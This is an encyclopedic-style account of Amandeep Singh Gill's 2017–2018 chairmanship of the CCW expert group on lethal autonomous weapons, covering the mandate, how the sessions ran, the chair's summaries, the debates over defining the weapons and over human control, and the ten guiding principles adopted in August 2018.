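# Amandeep Singh Gill as chair of the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons, 2017–2018

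## The treaty, the mandate and what a chair could do

Amandeep Singh Gill is an Indian diplomat who in 2017 and 2018 chaired the first three sessions of an intergovernmental expert group in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). These are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without the direct involvement of a human operator, though governments had no agreed definition at the time. The Group of Governmental Experts was set up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The Group's members disagreed on whether a new treaty was needed for such weapons, and they worked by consensus, so they could adopt a text only if no participating state objected. In August 2018 they agreed on ten "Possible Guiding Principles", and in 2019 the CCW's member states endorsed these and added an eleventh.

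### A treaty with room for additions

States concluded the CCW in October 1980, and it entered into force in December 1983. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings* (Evans, 2018) describes its purpose as restricting weapons that cause combatants needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The treaty is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. *Humanitarian arms control regimes*, a chapter by Davis, Boulanin and colleagues in the 2017 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls the CCW an umbrella treaty because its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols. The first three protocols dealt with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, with mines and booby traps, and with incendiary weapons. States later added one on blinding lasers and, in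 2003, one on explosive remnants of war.

A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have given notice of their consent to it. A state can belong to the CCW without joining all of its protocols. At the end of 2016 the convention had 123 High Contracting Parties, the treaty's term for states that have joined, while the protocol on explosive remnants of war had 91, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). Afghanistan and Lebanon joined the convention in 2017, bringing the total to 125 by SIPRI's count.

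Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cited the laser protocol, because states had outlawed blinding lasers before anyone had fully developed them. The CCW's record on other weapons was less encouraging. In 1996 its parties agreed only on weak rules for landmines, and Canada then started a separate process that produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Ten years later the parties failed to deal with cluster munitions, and Norway also started a separate process. Wareham (2016) recounts both episodes in *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban. The report says states could turn to another forum if the CCW talks stalled. Any chair of the talks therefore had to consider both that a state could block an agreement and that frustrated states could take the issue elsewhere.

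### From human rights to arms control

The UN Human Rights Council discussed autonomous weapons before the CCW did. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, an independent expert serving as UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, reported to the Council on what he called lethal autonomous robotics, weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". He asked who would answer for the acts of such a weapon and whether it could meet the requirements of IHL and the human right to life. Almost two dozen states spoke when the Council debated the matter that May.

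Within a year the discussion had moved. Gill (2020), in *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict*, writes that key delegations in Geneva saw the issue as a question of arms control and the laws of war more than one of human rights, and pushed for the CCW. He adds in a footnote that they included the main possessors and users of armed drones. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, also pushed for the move. In a May 2018 talk, published as Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kane recalled raising another Heyns report, on armed drones, with member states to shift the deliberations from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee. Sixteen countries in the disarmament committee spoke in favor of using the CCW.

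Kane and Gill give different reasons for the choice of forum. Kane points to the consensus rule, which lets a single state block a mandate or a decision in the CCW, whereas the General Assembly decides by majority. Gill, writing in the United Nations magazine *UN Chronicle* in 2018, stressed the treaty's flexible design, its balance between humanitarian principles and military necessity, and the fact that all the countries with established or emerging abilities in artificial intelligence had joined it. The two accounts are broadly compatible, because the militarily advanced states could take part in CCW talks without the risk of being outvoted. This put the states that cared most about human rights at a disadvantage. In November 2017 Sierra Leone's ambassador, Yvette Stevens, was still arguing that the Human Rights Council should keep the matter on its agenda too.

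Three informal meetings of experts followed, each lasting a week or less. Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the one in May 2014, and Michael Biontino of Germany chaired those in April 2015 and April 2016. Attendance rose from 87 states to 90 and then 94. The first two meetings each produced only a report by the chair in a personal capacity. For the third, states added a sentence to the mandate allowing the experts to "agree by consensus on recommendations for further work", according to the text reproduced by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The experts used this new power to recommend a formal group. Davis and colleagues report that this took several long rounds of informal negotiation, and that China and Russia were the most doubtful about the format.

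### The mandate

The CCW's states took up the recommendation at their Fifth Review Conference, in December 2016. Russia repeated that a formal group was premature but did not block the decision. Decision 1 of the conference established an "open-ended" Group, one without a fixed membership, on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)". The Group was to meet for ten days in 2017, keep to the recommendations agreed in April and report to that year's annual meeting of the parties. The conference named Gill as chair. According to Carnegie Council, where Kane's talk appeared, the non-aligned states had argued that after two Western European chairs it was their turn.

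Under the operative phrase, which came from the April recommendations, the Group was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Diplomats call this a discussion mandate. The Group could advise the parties, who would then decide what to do with the advice, whereas a negotiating mandate would have instructed it to draft a legally binding instrument. The list of topics was long, covering the characteristics of LAWS and a working definition, the application of international law, responsibility and accountability, ethics, regional and global stability, the threshold for armed conflict, arms races, the spread of the weapons to non-state actors, and cyber risks.

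Opinions of the mandate varied. Acheson (2016), in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, found it unambitious, given the pace of the technology. After the December decision the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, in *States agree to a formal process on autonomous weapons*, complained that states had taken "the most minimal steps possible". Kane was critical of how the Group then worked, but called the mandate "rather robust". Both views have some merit, since the permitted output was narrow but the subject matter was so wide that a chair could put almost any question about these weapons to the Group. The word "agree" also allowed the Group to produce a common text, even though Decision 1 contained no request for guiding principles.

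In November 2017 the parties renewed the arrangement for another ten days (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017). They applied the Review Conference's rules of procedure to the Group and specified that it would work and adopt its report by consensus. Gill stayed on as chair "without prejudice to the principle of geographical rotation", wording that preserved other regions' claims to the post.

### An open group, unlike those of the General Assembly

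The name "group of governmental experts" is confusing because the UN General Assembly appoints bodies with the same title that work quite differently. The best known are its groups on information security, which have had between fifteen and twenty-five members, each an expert appointed by a government. In the CCW's Group, every High Contracting Party is a member. States outside the treaty, international organisations, civil society and academia may also attend, as UNODA explains. ICT4Peace (2018), a foundation that works on technology and security, counted representatives of more than 82 countries in August 2018.

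Gill points out that the General Assembly's groups examine an issue and report, while an expert group under the CCW can also negotiate a protocol once the parties agree. The Group's discussions could therefore, in principle, lead to treaty negotiations in the same forum. This made the talks worthwhile for states that wanted a ban and gave states that did not want one a reason to watch the wording closely.

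The group was only partly open to non-governmental organisations, which could speak but could not submit official working papers and had to circulate their texts informally. Openness also increased the number of possible objectors, but a small group can fail to agree too. The General Assembly's information security group broke down in 2017, mainly over how international law applies to cyber conflict.

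### Fifteen days instead of twenty

At the informal meeting of April 2016 there was wide support for giving the Group about six weeks over two years. The parties planned four weeks, but Gill had three.

Gill lost one of his planned sessions because some states had not paid their share, SIPRI reports. The CCW's parties pay for their own meetings, and recently introduced UN accounting practices required the money to be available 90 days in advance. Decision 1 therefore scheduled the first session for 24–28 April 2017 if the finances were in order by 1 March, with 21–25 August as the fallback. The group met on neither date. Kane singled out Brazil, which had apparently paid nothing since 2010. Civil society groups spoke of a lost year.

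The loss of the earlier session halved the Group's meeting time in 2017, leaving only the week of 13–17 November, and meant that Gill could not test a draft beforehand. In those five days he had to introduce the subject to a formal body for the first time, hear the delegations and get them to agree on a text. The annual meeting of the parties, which was to receive the Group's report and decide on the following year's work, opened on 22 November. In 2018 the Group met as planned, on 9–13 April and 27–31 August, although the parties had made that schedule depend on the financial situation.

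### The chair's tools

A chair in this setting mainly influences what delegations discuss, in what order and from which text. Biontino had made extensive use of this influence. Before the April 2016 meeting he circulated a "food for thought" paper, a draft agenda and a list of speakers. He invited 34 academics and other specialists to open the discussions, and asked eight ambassadors, including those of Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka, France and South Korea, to run sessions as "friends of the chair". He promised draft recommendations at the start of the week, held open consultations on the Wednesday evening and offered to meet delegations individually. A chair can also use drafting to seek a compromise, as Wareham's account shows. The Campaign and several states wanted "meaningful human control" over weapons, while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The recommendations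 used the phrase "appropriate human involvement", which was awkward but which Biontino saw as a rapprochement.

Gill inherited most of these tools. Reaching Critical Will's archive of the 2017 session includes his food-for-thought paper and a chair's summary of the discussions, which was the only text a chair could write without everyone's agreement. He set up four panels of experts for that session and invited another panel in 2018.

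The chair could not use any of these tools to force a result. A chair proposes an agenda, but the states adopt it and can refuse to. At the annual meeting of November 2017, the British chair, Matthew Rowland, presented a revised agenda after consulting the parties, found no consensus for it, and had to return to the version from three months earlier. Gill also could not put a disputed sentence to a vote or turn a mandate to discuss into a mandate to negotiate. His draft had to be cautious enough that no state would object, but one that was too thin would satisfy almost nobody.

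### Gill's idea of the job

Gill was an engineer by training and had spent much of his career on disarmament before he became chair. He had taken part in talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and on civil nuclear agreements between India and its partners, had represented India at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and had sat on India's Artificial Intelligence Task Force. He writes that in disarmament negotiations and discussions between 2010 and 2017 he never saw the diplomats deal with industry, an experience that bears on how he later ran the sessions. He later worked for the UN on digital policy, and had just become the Secretary-General's envoy on technology when he spoke with two colleagues in Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill*.

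Gill described the chair's role in The Verge's *Inside the United Nations' effort to regulate autonomous killer robots* (August 2018), shortly before the last of his three sessions. "As chair, I don't have a view on what option states should take," he said. He said his task was to make sure the results of the discussion could support whichever option they chose, whether a binding protocol, a political declaration or better use of existing rules such as the legal review of new weapons. No option had consensus at that point.

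It is a conventional position for a UN chair, and under the consensus rule probably the only one that would have kept every delegation in the room. But in effect it favoured the opponents of a treaty, who wanted existing law to stay as it was, because nothing would change while states were still working on common understandings. Kane made a similar complaint. Gill had argued that the Group could not examine solutions "if we don't have the diagnosis right", and Kane thought this very conservative for a body with such a mandate. By May 2018 Kane had gathered from consultations that some thought Gill too cautious, and suggested that he appoint friends of the chair, as Biontino had. For the August session Gill hoped only for a good report with "some building blocks" on the character of the weapons, the human role in using them, the policy options and the review of new technology.

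## Running the sessions and writing the chair's summaries

Gill opened the Group's first session in November 2017 before delegations from 86 countries. His three-page food-for-thought paper, which they had received by September, asked them broad questions about the technology, its military effects, and the law and ethics of using it. Some academics also replied, including Bode and Huelss (2017), whose *The Implications of Emerging Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* took up his questions on military effects. Governments submitted nine working papers, and Wareham notes that Russia and the United States contributed for the first time. Neither wanted a treaty, so it helped Gill to have their positions in writing before he drafted a text that both would have to accept.

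### Four panels and a draft

Invited experts spoke for much of the week. They sat on four panels of six speakers, which covered technology, military effects, law and ethics, and cross-cutting questions. Gill writes that he wanted to separate the technology from the hype and the "dystopian fantasies", and to bring lawyers, soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs into one discussion.

*Confronting reality* (Acheson, 2017), an account from the room, reports that Gill tried to keep the first afternoon's discussion on artificial intelligence in general, but delegates kept returning to weapons. When Russia argued that deployment was a long way off, the panelists disagreed, saying that a weapon able to comply with IHL was a long way off but that a crude one, set to attack a single category of people, was already possible. Two of them, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, said that states could verify a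 ban with industry's help, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Gill could hardly have made either point himself, since as chair he professed no view on the options.

Supporters of a ban still disliked the format. Human Rights Watch (2017) asked the delegates when the CCW would move "from talk shop or graduate seminar to action". On Thursday a dozen states, including Austria, Brazil and Switzerland, also asked for fewer panels and more discussion of policy. These complaints had some basis, because the last panel met on Friday morning, after Gill had circulated his draft conclusions.

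In that draft he avoided any term closely identified with one delegation. Brazil worried that the phrase "human involvement" would prejudge the debate on human control. *In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson, 2017) reports that Gill replied he had chosen it to avoid the competing terms. Brazil and Egypt also objected to describing the weapons as "potential", since the Group might need to consider some existing systems, while Russia wanted the word kept. Gill argued that without it the text would imply that someone had already deployed such weapons. Two drafts also said that civilian industry, not the military, was driving the technology, but *These are the droids we're looking for* (Acheson, 2017) records that states opposed to the claim got it removed.

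### Agreement on humanitarian law

Paragraph 16(b) was the conclusion that mattered most for later work. In it, the Group affirmed that IHL "continues to apply fully" to all weapons, including any LAWS that states might develop or use. China asked the Group to delete the paragraph. Switzerland answered that deleting it would raise doubts about whether IHL covered some weapons, and that keeping it would not legitimise any of them. Eight other states agreed with Switzerland. China then proposed stating that such weapons "should fully comply" with IHL and that states should examine further whether existing IHL was sufficient. New Zealand wanted "must" instead of "should", and the United States thought the sentence on sufficiency was premature.

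The wording mattered because China's version would have invited a discussion of new law, while the chair's version confirmed existing law. China did not block the paragraph. It had said earlier that it saw no consensus on the conclusions but would go along with them if the others were content.

In the same year, the General Assembly's information security group had broken down over a similar question. Gill attributes the different result in Geneva to the subject matter. The CCW's Group was discussing lethal weapons for use in armed conflict, which IHL governs, and the Chinese delegate received this answer in November. In the cyber talks, states do not agree that the tools are weapons, and much of the hostile activity takes place in peacetime. Gill cites Russia's 2020 comments to a later UN working group that imposing IHL fully and automatically on information technology in peacetime was potentially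 dangerous.

This is convincing as far as it goes, but the delegations also gave up little by accepting the paragraph. Brazil, Cuba and Pakistan held that autonomous weapons could never comply with IHL, so they saw its full application as an argument for a ban. The United States and Israel could accept the same sentence because they relied on existing law and national weapons reviews. Before Gill tabled his draft, Acheson (2017) had found in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* that every participating state accepted that IHL applied, so Gill was largely writing down an existing agreement. Having it in writing was still useful, and Gill believes that the principles of 2018 would have been impossible without it.

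According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, the states also concluded that the CCW was the appropriate forum, that responsibility for deploying a new weapon stays with states, and that the Group's work should not hamper civilian research. They negotiated hardest over the topics for 2018 and settled on characterization, human-machine interaction and the options for a response.

### "Humans are still in charge"

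On Friday afternoon Gill released a revised draft together with his summary of the discussions. Most states told him the draft lacked ambition and urgency. He replied that from a national perspective he shared their disappointment, but that it could sharpen the focus of the following year's talks. The states adopted the report at about seven that evening.

Observers were less patient. Teicher (2017), in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*, wrote that the Group "has run in circles" and had yet to answer questions under discussion since 2014. Acheson blamed the consensus rule, arguing that the vast majority of states was ready to act. Public attention was unusually high that week because campaigners had released *Slaughterbots* on the eve of the session. In the seven-minute film, swarms of small drones use facial recognition to pick out and kill people. Simon (2017), in *Calls mount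 for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks*, reported for the news agency AFP that activists warned time was running out.

Gill answered the criticism when he spoke to reporters on the last day. "The robots are not taking over the world," he said, according to TheJournal.ie. "Humans are still in charge," he added, and he cautioned against "emotionalising or dramatising" the issue. He also made clear that a ban, or even agreed rules, remained a distant prospect, according to a wire report reposted in Slashdot's *'Robots Are Not Taking Over,' Says Head of UN Body*. The Independent contrasted his remark with a warning at the UN that an arms race was already under way.

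The remark was a poor reply to the critics, few of whom had claimed that robots were taking over. The experts on Gill's own technology panel feared unintelligent weapons that people would choose to deploy. But his estimate of what the Group could soon deliver was realistic.

### A report in two parts

Gill's 2017 and 2018 reports each have short conclusions and recommendations, which every state has to accept. A longer chair's summary, in an annex, describes what delegations argued. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) has about four pages of agreed findings and about twelve pages of summary. States adopt the report as a whole, but one of its paragraphs states that the summary was "prepared under the Chairperson's responsibility". Mexico and Pakistan had asked for wording like this in November 2017, when Gill wanted states to read the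 summary before they decided on the wording.

Gill wrote in the United Nations magazine *UN Chronicle* that the summary was a "practical device" for capturing the diversity of views without blocking the "pithier conclusions". The 2018 annex, for example, contains a proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile for negotiations on a binding instrument, a German proposal for work on an "Outcome Document", and the view that IHL needs no adaptation. No state had to endorse any of these for them to be included. If the text had required strict consensus, some state would probably have objected to each of them, and they would have been left out.

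The chair's summary also had a drawback that delegations understood. A sentence in it binds no state, and nobody can later cite it as agreed. When France suggested in November 2017 moving two sentences on human-machine interaction from the conclusions to the summary, Austria, Brazil and Ireland refused.

The chair also decides which views to include in the summary and how much weight to give them. Brazil had wanted the 2017 report to record that a clear majority favoured a binding instrument. In the 2018 summary, Gill wrote that "some delegations" thought applying existing law better would be enough and that "other delegations" thought new binding provisions were necessary. This wording does not show which group was larger.

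His choices did not all favour one side. In the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), which covers only the April session, he reported the point that terms such as human control "did not create an obligation under IHL". The final version describes these terms only as "not expressly foreseen by IHL". He also added a comprehensive ban to the list of possible binding provisions, along with a positive requirement to keep human control over critical functions, chiefly the selection and engagement of targets. Both changes brought the summary closer to the views of those who wanted a treaty.

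In the opening paragraph of the ten principles of August 2018, the states noted the "potential challenges" that the technologies pose to IHL, and a footnote at that point connects the two parts by referring to the chair's summary. The states agreed that there might be challenges but left the description of them to a text for which only the chair was responsible.

Later chairs kept writing summaries. In 2021 the Group could not agree on a report for that year's review conference, but a chair's summary recorded its discussions, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021). A summary can therefore record what was discussed when the Group fails to reach consensus, but it cannot replace an agreement.

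### April 2018: characterization in place of a definition

Gill changed the format for the April session, holding one expert panel instead of four and giving its five members specific questions, such as whether a complete loss of human control could ever be acceptable. Two of the five were women, after Canada complained in November about the lack of women's voices. Delegations spent most of the week in discussion among themselves. Until then, they had been stuck on two questions.

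One was the definition of the weapons. In November Israel had said it was too early to define them, while Britain had said it was too early to ban them without a definition. Acheson called this a catch-22, and Teicher reports that some states saw the insistence on a definition as a sort of filibuster. But states also disagreed about what the definition should cover. France, Germany and Russia wanted to cover only future systems, and Brazil would not exclude existing ones. Britain had in mind a machine able to understand a high level of intent and choose its own course of action, which probably described nothing then in service. Norway spoke of a system that can search for, identify and engage targets without human intervention, which might include defensive guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Whichever wording won, only some states would have had to worry about weapons they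 already owned.

The topic "characterization" offered a way round this. The word was not entirely neutral, since the United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) had urged the Group to identify characteristics and not to negotiate a definition. But Britain and Poland were also willing to work on characteristics, and states that wanted a definition could treat the exercise as a first step. Gill gave the delegations four approaches as a point of reference:

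- In the separative approach, they set aside the features that are irrelevant to the CCW's purposes and collect those that are definitely relevant.
- In the cumulative approach, they put every kind of feature on a master list, from physical performance to reliability, and then test each against technical, humanitarian or security criteria.
- In the accountability approach, they leave levels of autonomy aside and ask which functions and decisions people hand over to the machine, in what setting, and how states and humans remain answerable.
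- In the purpose-oriented and effect-based approach, they start from the consequences that they want or want to avoid.

Gill calls the method a "LEGO exercise", in which delegations stacked the attributes they might need without picking any early. His April summary has five candidate descriptions of an autonomous weapon, and his final summary has nine. In April he also reported a feeling that some of the most divisive points could wait, including whether the weapon had to be lethal, whether it already existed, whether it had a "stop button" and how much it had to learn by itself.

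A state could now add its own description without first getting a rival's rejected. By August the Group had agreed that technical features alone might not be enough to characterize the weapons, and that it needed to focus on the human role in the use of force. Gill argues that an early definition could have missed some routes to such weapons while the technology was still developing. However, the nine descriptions are inconsistent. One is of a system with no human control after activation, and another is of a system over which human oversight "may still be present". Nobody had to reconcile them, though according to the summary a definition "would be eventually essential".

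### The sunrise slide

The other blocked question was human control. According to Gill, "meaningful human control" attracted some states because it seemed to secure compliance with IHL without further norms, and others found it problematic for the same reason. States also meant different things by it. In November the Netherlands had argued that human control "on the wider loop", which includes the planning around an attack, would make a ban unnecessary. Brazil replied that such control might help establish who was responsible, but that a weapon's compatibility with IHL depended on control in the "inner loop".

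Gill answered with a diagram that delegates called the sunrise slide. It divided a weapon's life into stages at which people can direct or check it, so that delegations could discuss what humans should do at each stage before agreeing on a term for that role. The April version had four stages: research and development; testing and evaluation; deployment, command and control; and use and abort. Some delegations wanted to add a stage for national policy at the start and one for assessment at the end. By August Gill had included both, as political direction before development and post-use assessment, and had added training to the deployment stage. In the agreed part of the 2018 report, the Group endorsed the idea that accountability "threads together" all six stages.

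An anti-tank artillery round that was among the weapons delegations presented in 2018 shows how the slide works. The round, in service for fifteen years, releases two munitions. Each scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, fires if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself. People design the weapon, test it, review its legality and choose the target area, but nobody can stop it after the release. On the slide, human involvement is considerable up to deployment and stops partway through use. Two states had passed the weapon in legal reviews, and the presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead. A delegation that wanted control in the inner loop could object that people had no control at the stage it considered decisive. The slide made it easier to see where delegations disagreed, but it contained no rule about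 how much control is enough at any stage, or whether more at one stage can compensate for less at another.

Another objection concerned regulation. A line on the slide indicated that national rules could cover every stage, while international rules might reach only some. Gill accepts that at first glance this seems to put research and testing beyond international regulation, but replies that the extent of international rules is still open. He compares the international, national and industry regimes to "sliding doors".

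### 192 ways to describe the human role

Gill also collected the terms delegations were using and arranged them in a table around the word "human". All the other entries were in brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that is not yet agreed.

| Part of the phrase | Entries |
|---|---|
| Verb (4) | ensuring, exerting, maintaining, preserving |
| Qualifier (6) | appropriate, meaningful, minimum indispensable extent of, minimum level of, substantive, sufficient |
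| Fixed word | human |
| Noun (8) | control, decision, involvement, judgment, participation, responsibility, supervision, validation |

A phrase takes one entry from each row, so four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns give 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 possible phrases, not counting those that omit a bracketed word. They include "maintaining meaningful human control", which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots would have welcomed, "ensuring appropriate human judgment", which is close to the American formula, and "preserving a minimum level of human supervision", which nobody was campaigning for.

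Gill used the table to turn a contest between two slogans into separate choices. The qualifier concerns how much human involvement there must be, and the noun concerns what kind. The choice of noun matters in the case of the anti-tank round, because a commander who selects the target area has exercised judgment but has no control over the munitions once they are released. The table also gave the Campaign's phrase and the American one equal standing, so a delegation could discuss either without conceding anything.

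Gill described the list as non-exhaustive and "for further discussion", and it did not bring the Group any closer to choosing a term. The same eighteen entries appear in his April summary and, after four months of further talks, in the one annexed to the final report. At the end of the April session he said that the human element had emerged as a central consideration "regardless of how it is worded".

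## How the ten principles were negotiated in August 2018

Gill's last session as chair opened on Monday 27 August 2018. He told reporters that day that states were split between those that wanted a legal ban, those that wanted a political agreement without legal force, and those that wanted no change. According to Keaten (2018), in *Experts assemble for UN-hosted meeting on 'killer robots'*, he also said that the Group was "coming closer to an agreement" on guiding principles, which he called "not an insignificant outcome". But the Group's official task that week was to recommend what the CCW's parties should do about the weapons in 2019, as Acheson (2018) noted in *A simple premise*, and the camps were far apart on that question.

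### Four options

The Non-Aligned Movement, the largest bloc of states at the UN, called for a legally binding instrument in Wednesday's debate. So did the African Group, Austria, Brazil and Mexico, according to Acheson (2018) in *New law needed now*. Surber (2018), an adviser to ICT4Peace, writes in *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues* that these states wanted everyone to follow the same rules. Opponents called a treaty premature, and Acheson replied that a treaty meant to prevent a weapon has to be made before the weapon exists.

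These states wanted different kinds of treaty. Colombia, Iraq, Pakistan and Panama called for an immediate ban, while Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a binding instrument to ensure human control. China wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. It also defined them narrowly, as Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen explain in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of SIPRI's 2019 yearbook. The Chinese proposal covered only weapons with five features, one of which was that nobody could stop an attack after activation, so it would have excluded any weapon that a person could still stop.

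The number of states that wanted a treaty is hard to establish. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 88 participating states in *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty* and wrote that a majority of them proposed negotiations. Surber also writes that most states favoured a binding instrument or at least a declaration, but names only 26 supporting the binding instrument. A majority for a treaty requires counting states that supported it only through a bloc's statement, such as India, which belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement but is not on Surber's list.

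France and Germany proposed a political declaration setting out principles such as the necessity of human control and the importance of human accountability. A code of conduct might have followed. They argued that the declaration would send a strong signal while leaving time for deeper discussion, and hoped that both sides of the treaty dispute could accept it. By Acheson's count, ten other states, including Ireland, Norway, Sri Lanka and Switzerland, seemed to support the idea, and Britain was open to discussing it. Acheson objected that the United States and Russia could reject a declaration as easily as a treaty. Both opposed it, which removed much of its appeal as a compromise.

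Other proposals concerned practical measures under existing law, mainly the legal reviews of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. Argentina submitted a paper on strengthening such reviews, and Australia described its own procedure. The United Nations report on the session mentions the idea of a compendium of good national practice. It also notes that few reviews are public, which makes their quality hard to assess, and that some delegations thought verifying them could amount to interference in a state's national affairs.

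The United States and Russia held that states needed only to apply and comply with existing law. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) sets out the American reasoning. It draws on a Pentagon directive that aims to minimise "unintended engagements", in which force harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target. On this view, what matters is that the weapon does what its commander intends, and engineering, testing and training can ensure that. The right amount of human control therefore varies with the weapon and its surroundings.

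Ayman Sorour, of the non-governmental organisation Protection, replied that conflicts in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere had shown clear violations of the law, including by states that now called it sufficient. His point about compliance was fair, but it did not show a gap in the law, and states could break a new treaty too.

In paragraph 28 of the report, the Group listed all four options: a binding instrument, a political declaration, further work on human-machine interaction and existing obligations, and no further legal measures because IHL already applies in full. It added that the options were "not necessarily mutually exclusive". The Group did not name the states that backed each option, so the paragraph does not show that far more states had asked for a treaty than for no new measures.

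### From Wednesday's draft to Saturday morning

Gill circulated his draft conclusions and recommendations on Wednesday evening, a few hours after the debate on the options. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists further drafts dated 30 and 31 August and the final text of 1 September. Reaching Critical Will's daily reports give the most detailed account of the bargaining. It is an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, so its reports are more reliable on what delegations asked for than on why they asked for it.

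The Wednesday draft already recommended ten more days of talks in 2019 under a renewed mandate. Gill had apparently concluded that the Group would not agree on anything stronger. Supporters of a treaty therefore started negotiating from a text that omitted their main demand, and they needed everyone's consent to add it.

On Thursday the delegations went through the draft. The speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows about a hundred interventions by fewer than thirty states, with Russia and China speaking most often. Acheson (2018) writes in *Effectuating our intention* that some delegations suggested so many changes that they "essentially rewrote the document". Delegations disagreed about definitions, how prescriptive the language should be, and whether to call the problems "potential", a word they had already argued over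 in 2017. Germany did not want the text to imply that autonomous weapons would one day be in operation.

Most governments described the weapons in terms of human control over them, so the text's chapter on characterization overlapped with its chapter on the human role. Surber reports that the Group rejected a proposal to merge the two.

The talks ran several hours late on Thursday and about eight hours late on Friday. Delegates went without dinner, shared snacks, and finished between 1:10 and 1:15 a.m. on Saturday, 1 September. Boulanin and colleagues describe the result as "much slimmer" than the original draft, with language that every state could accept.

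### The ten principles

The states affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Five of the principles have at least a partial forerunner in the November 2017 conclusions, which Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* summarises.

| | Principle, in short | Forerunner in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | IHL continues to apply fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS. | Yes |
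| (b) | Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. This should cover a weapon's whole life cycle. | In part: states remain responsible for deploying new weapons |
| (c) | States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command and control. | In part, as for (b) |
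| (d) | States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. | No |
| (e) | States developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, cyber-security, and the risks of proliferation and of acquisition by terrorists. | No |
| (f) | Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. | No |
| (g) | States should consider the use of these technologies in upholding compliance with IHL and other legal obligations. | No |
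| (h) | Policymakers should not anthropomorphize the technologies. | No |
| (i) | Work in the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies. | Yes |
| (j) | The CCW offers an appropriate framework for the issue and seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian considerations. | Yes |

The verbs in the principles reflect the argument over prescriptive language. The states used "must" for responsibility, accountability and the legality of new weapons, and tied the last two to their existing obligations under international law. They used "should" for security, risk assessment and the other new points.

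Principle (d) closely follows Article 36 of Additional Protocol I but does not name it, and it applies "in accordance with States' obligations under international law". This wording probably made the principle easier for states outside the protocol, such as the United States, to accept.

### How "benefits" left the text

In his draft, Gill had suggested that autonomous weapons might help uphold international law. The United States had argued this since April, when it submitted a working paper on the humanitarian benefits of the technology. Two of Gill's invited experts had made similar arguments. In April Viacheslav Pshikhopov, a Russian roboticist, said that human error caused ten per cent of all losses of unmanned systems. Christopher Korpela, an American lieutenant colonel who teaches at West Point, said on the first day of the August session that if autonomy improved compliance with international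 humanitarian law, using it would be more ethical than not using it.

Australia asked Gill to say more about the benefits of autonomous weapons, while several other governments wanted every mention of benefits deleted. *Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018) reports that on the last night Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico refused to accept any principles that included the word. They considered the weapons a threat to international security and international law, and did not want to sign a text that recommended them.

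The result was a compromise, principle (g), under which "consideration should be given" to using the technologies in upholding compliance with the law. The Latin American states removed the word "benefits" from the entire agreed part of the report, and the wording allows a state to consider a use and then reject it. The United States and Australia kept the link between autonomy and legal compliance, which they can cite when they present a new system as more precise. The word "benefits" appears only in the annexed chair's summary, where Gill wrote that several delegations wanted to assess "possible humanitarian and military benefits" further.

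The Latin American states probably got less out of this than they wanted. The principle does not mention the opposite possibility, that autonomy could make compliance harder. Knut Dörmann of the International Committee of the Red Cross had argued on the same panel as Korpela that when a machine starts an attack by itself, its users cannot be sure where, when or against what it will strike, so they risk breaking the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. The states came closest to this in the opening paragraph of the principles, where they noted "potential challenges" to IHL.

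### Ethics in place of human rights law

Delegations disagreed over whether human rights law should guide the Group. Unlike international humanitarian law, human rights law also applies in peacetime, for instance when police use force. The United States and Russia argued that it did not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons. Acheson called this an "appalling" retreat from 2016, when there had been wide agreement that it did, and noted that the delegates were sitting in the Human Rights Council's chamber. Austria and Costa Rica insisted that the conclusions refer to ethics and human rights.

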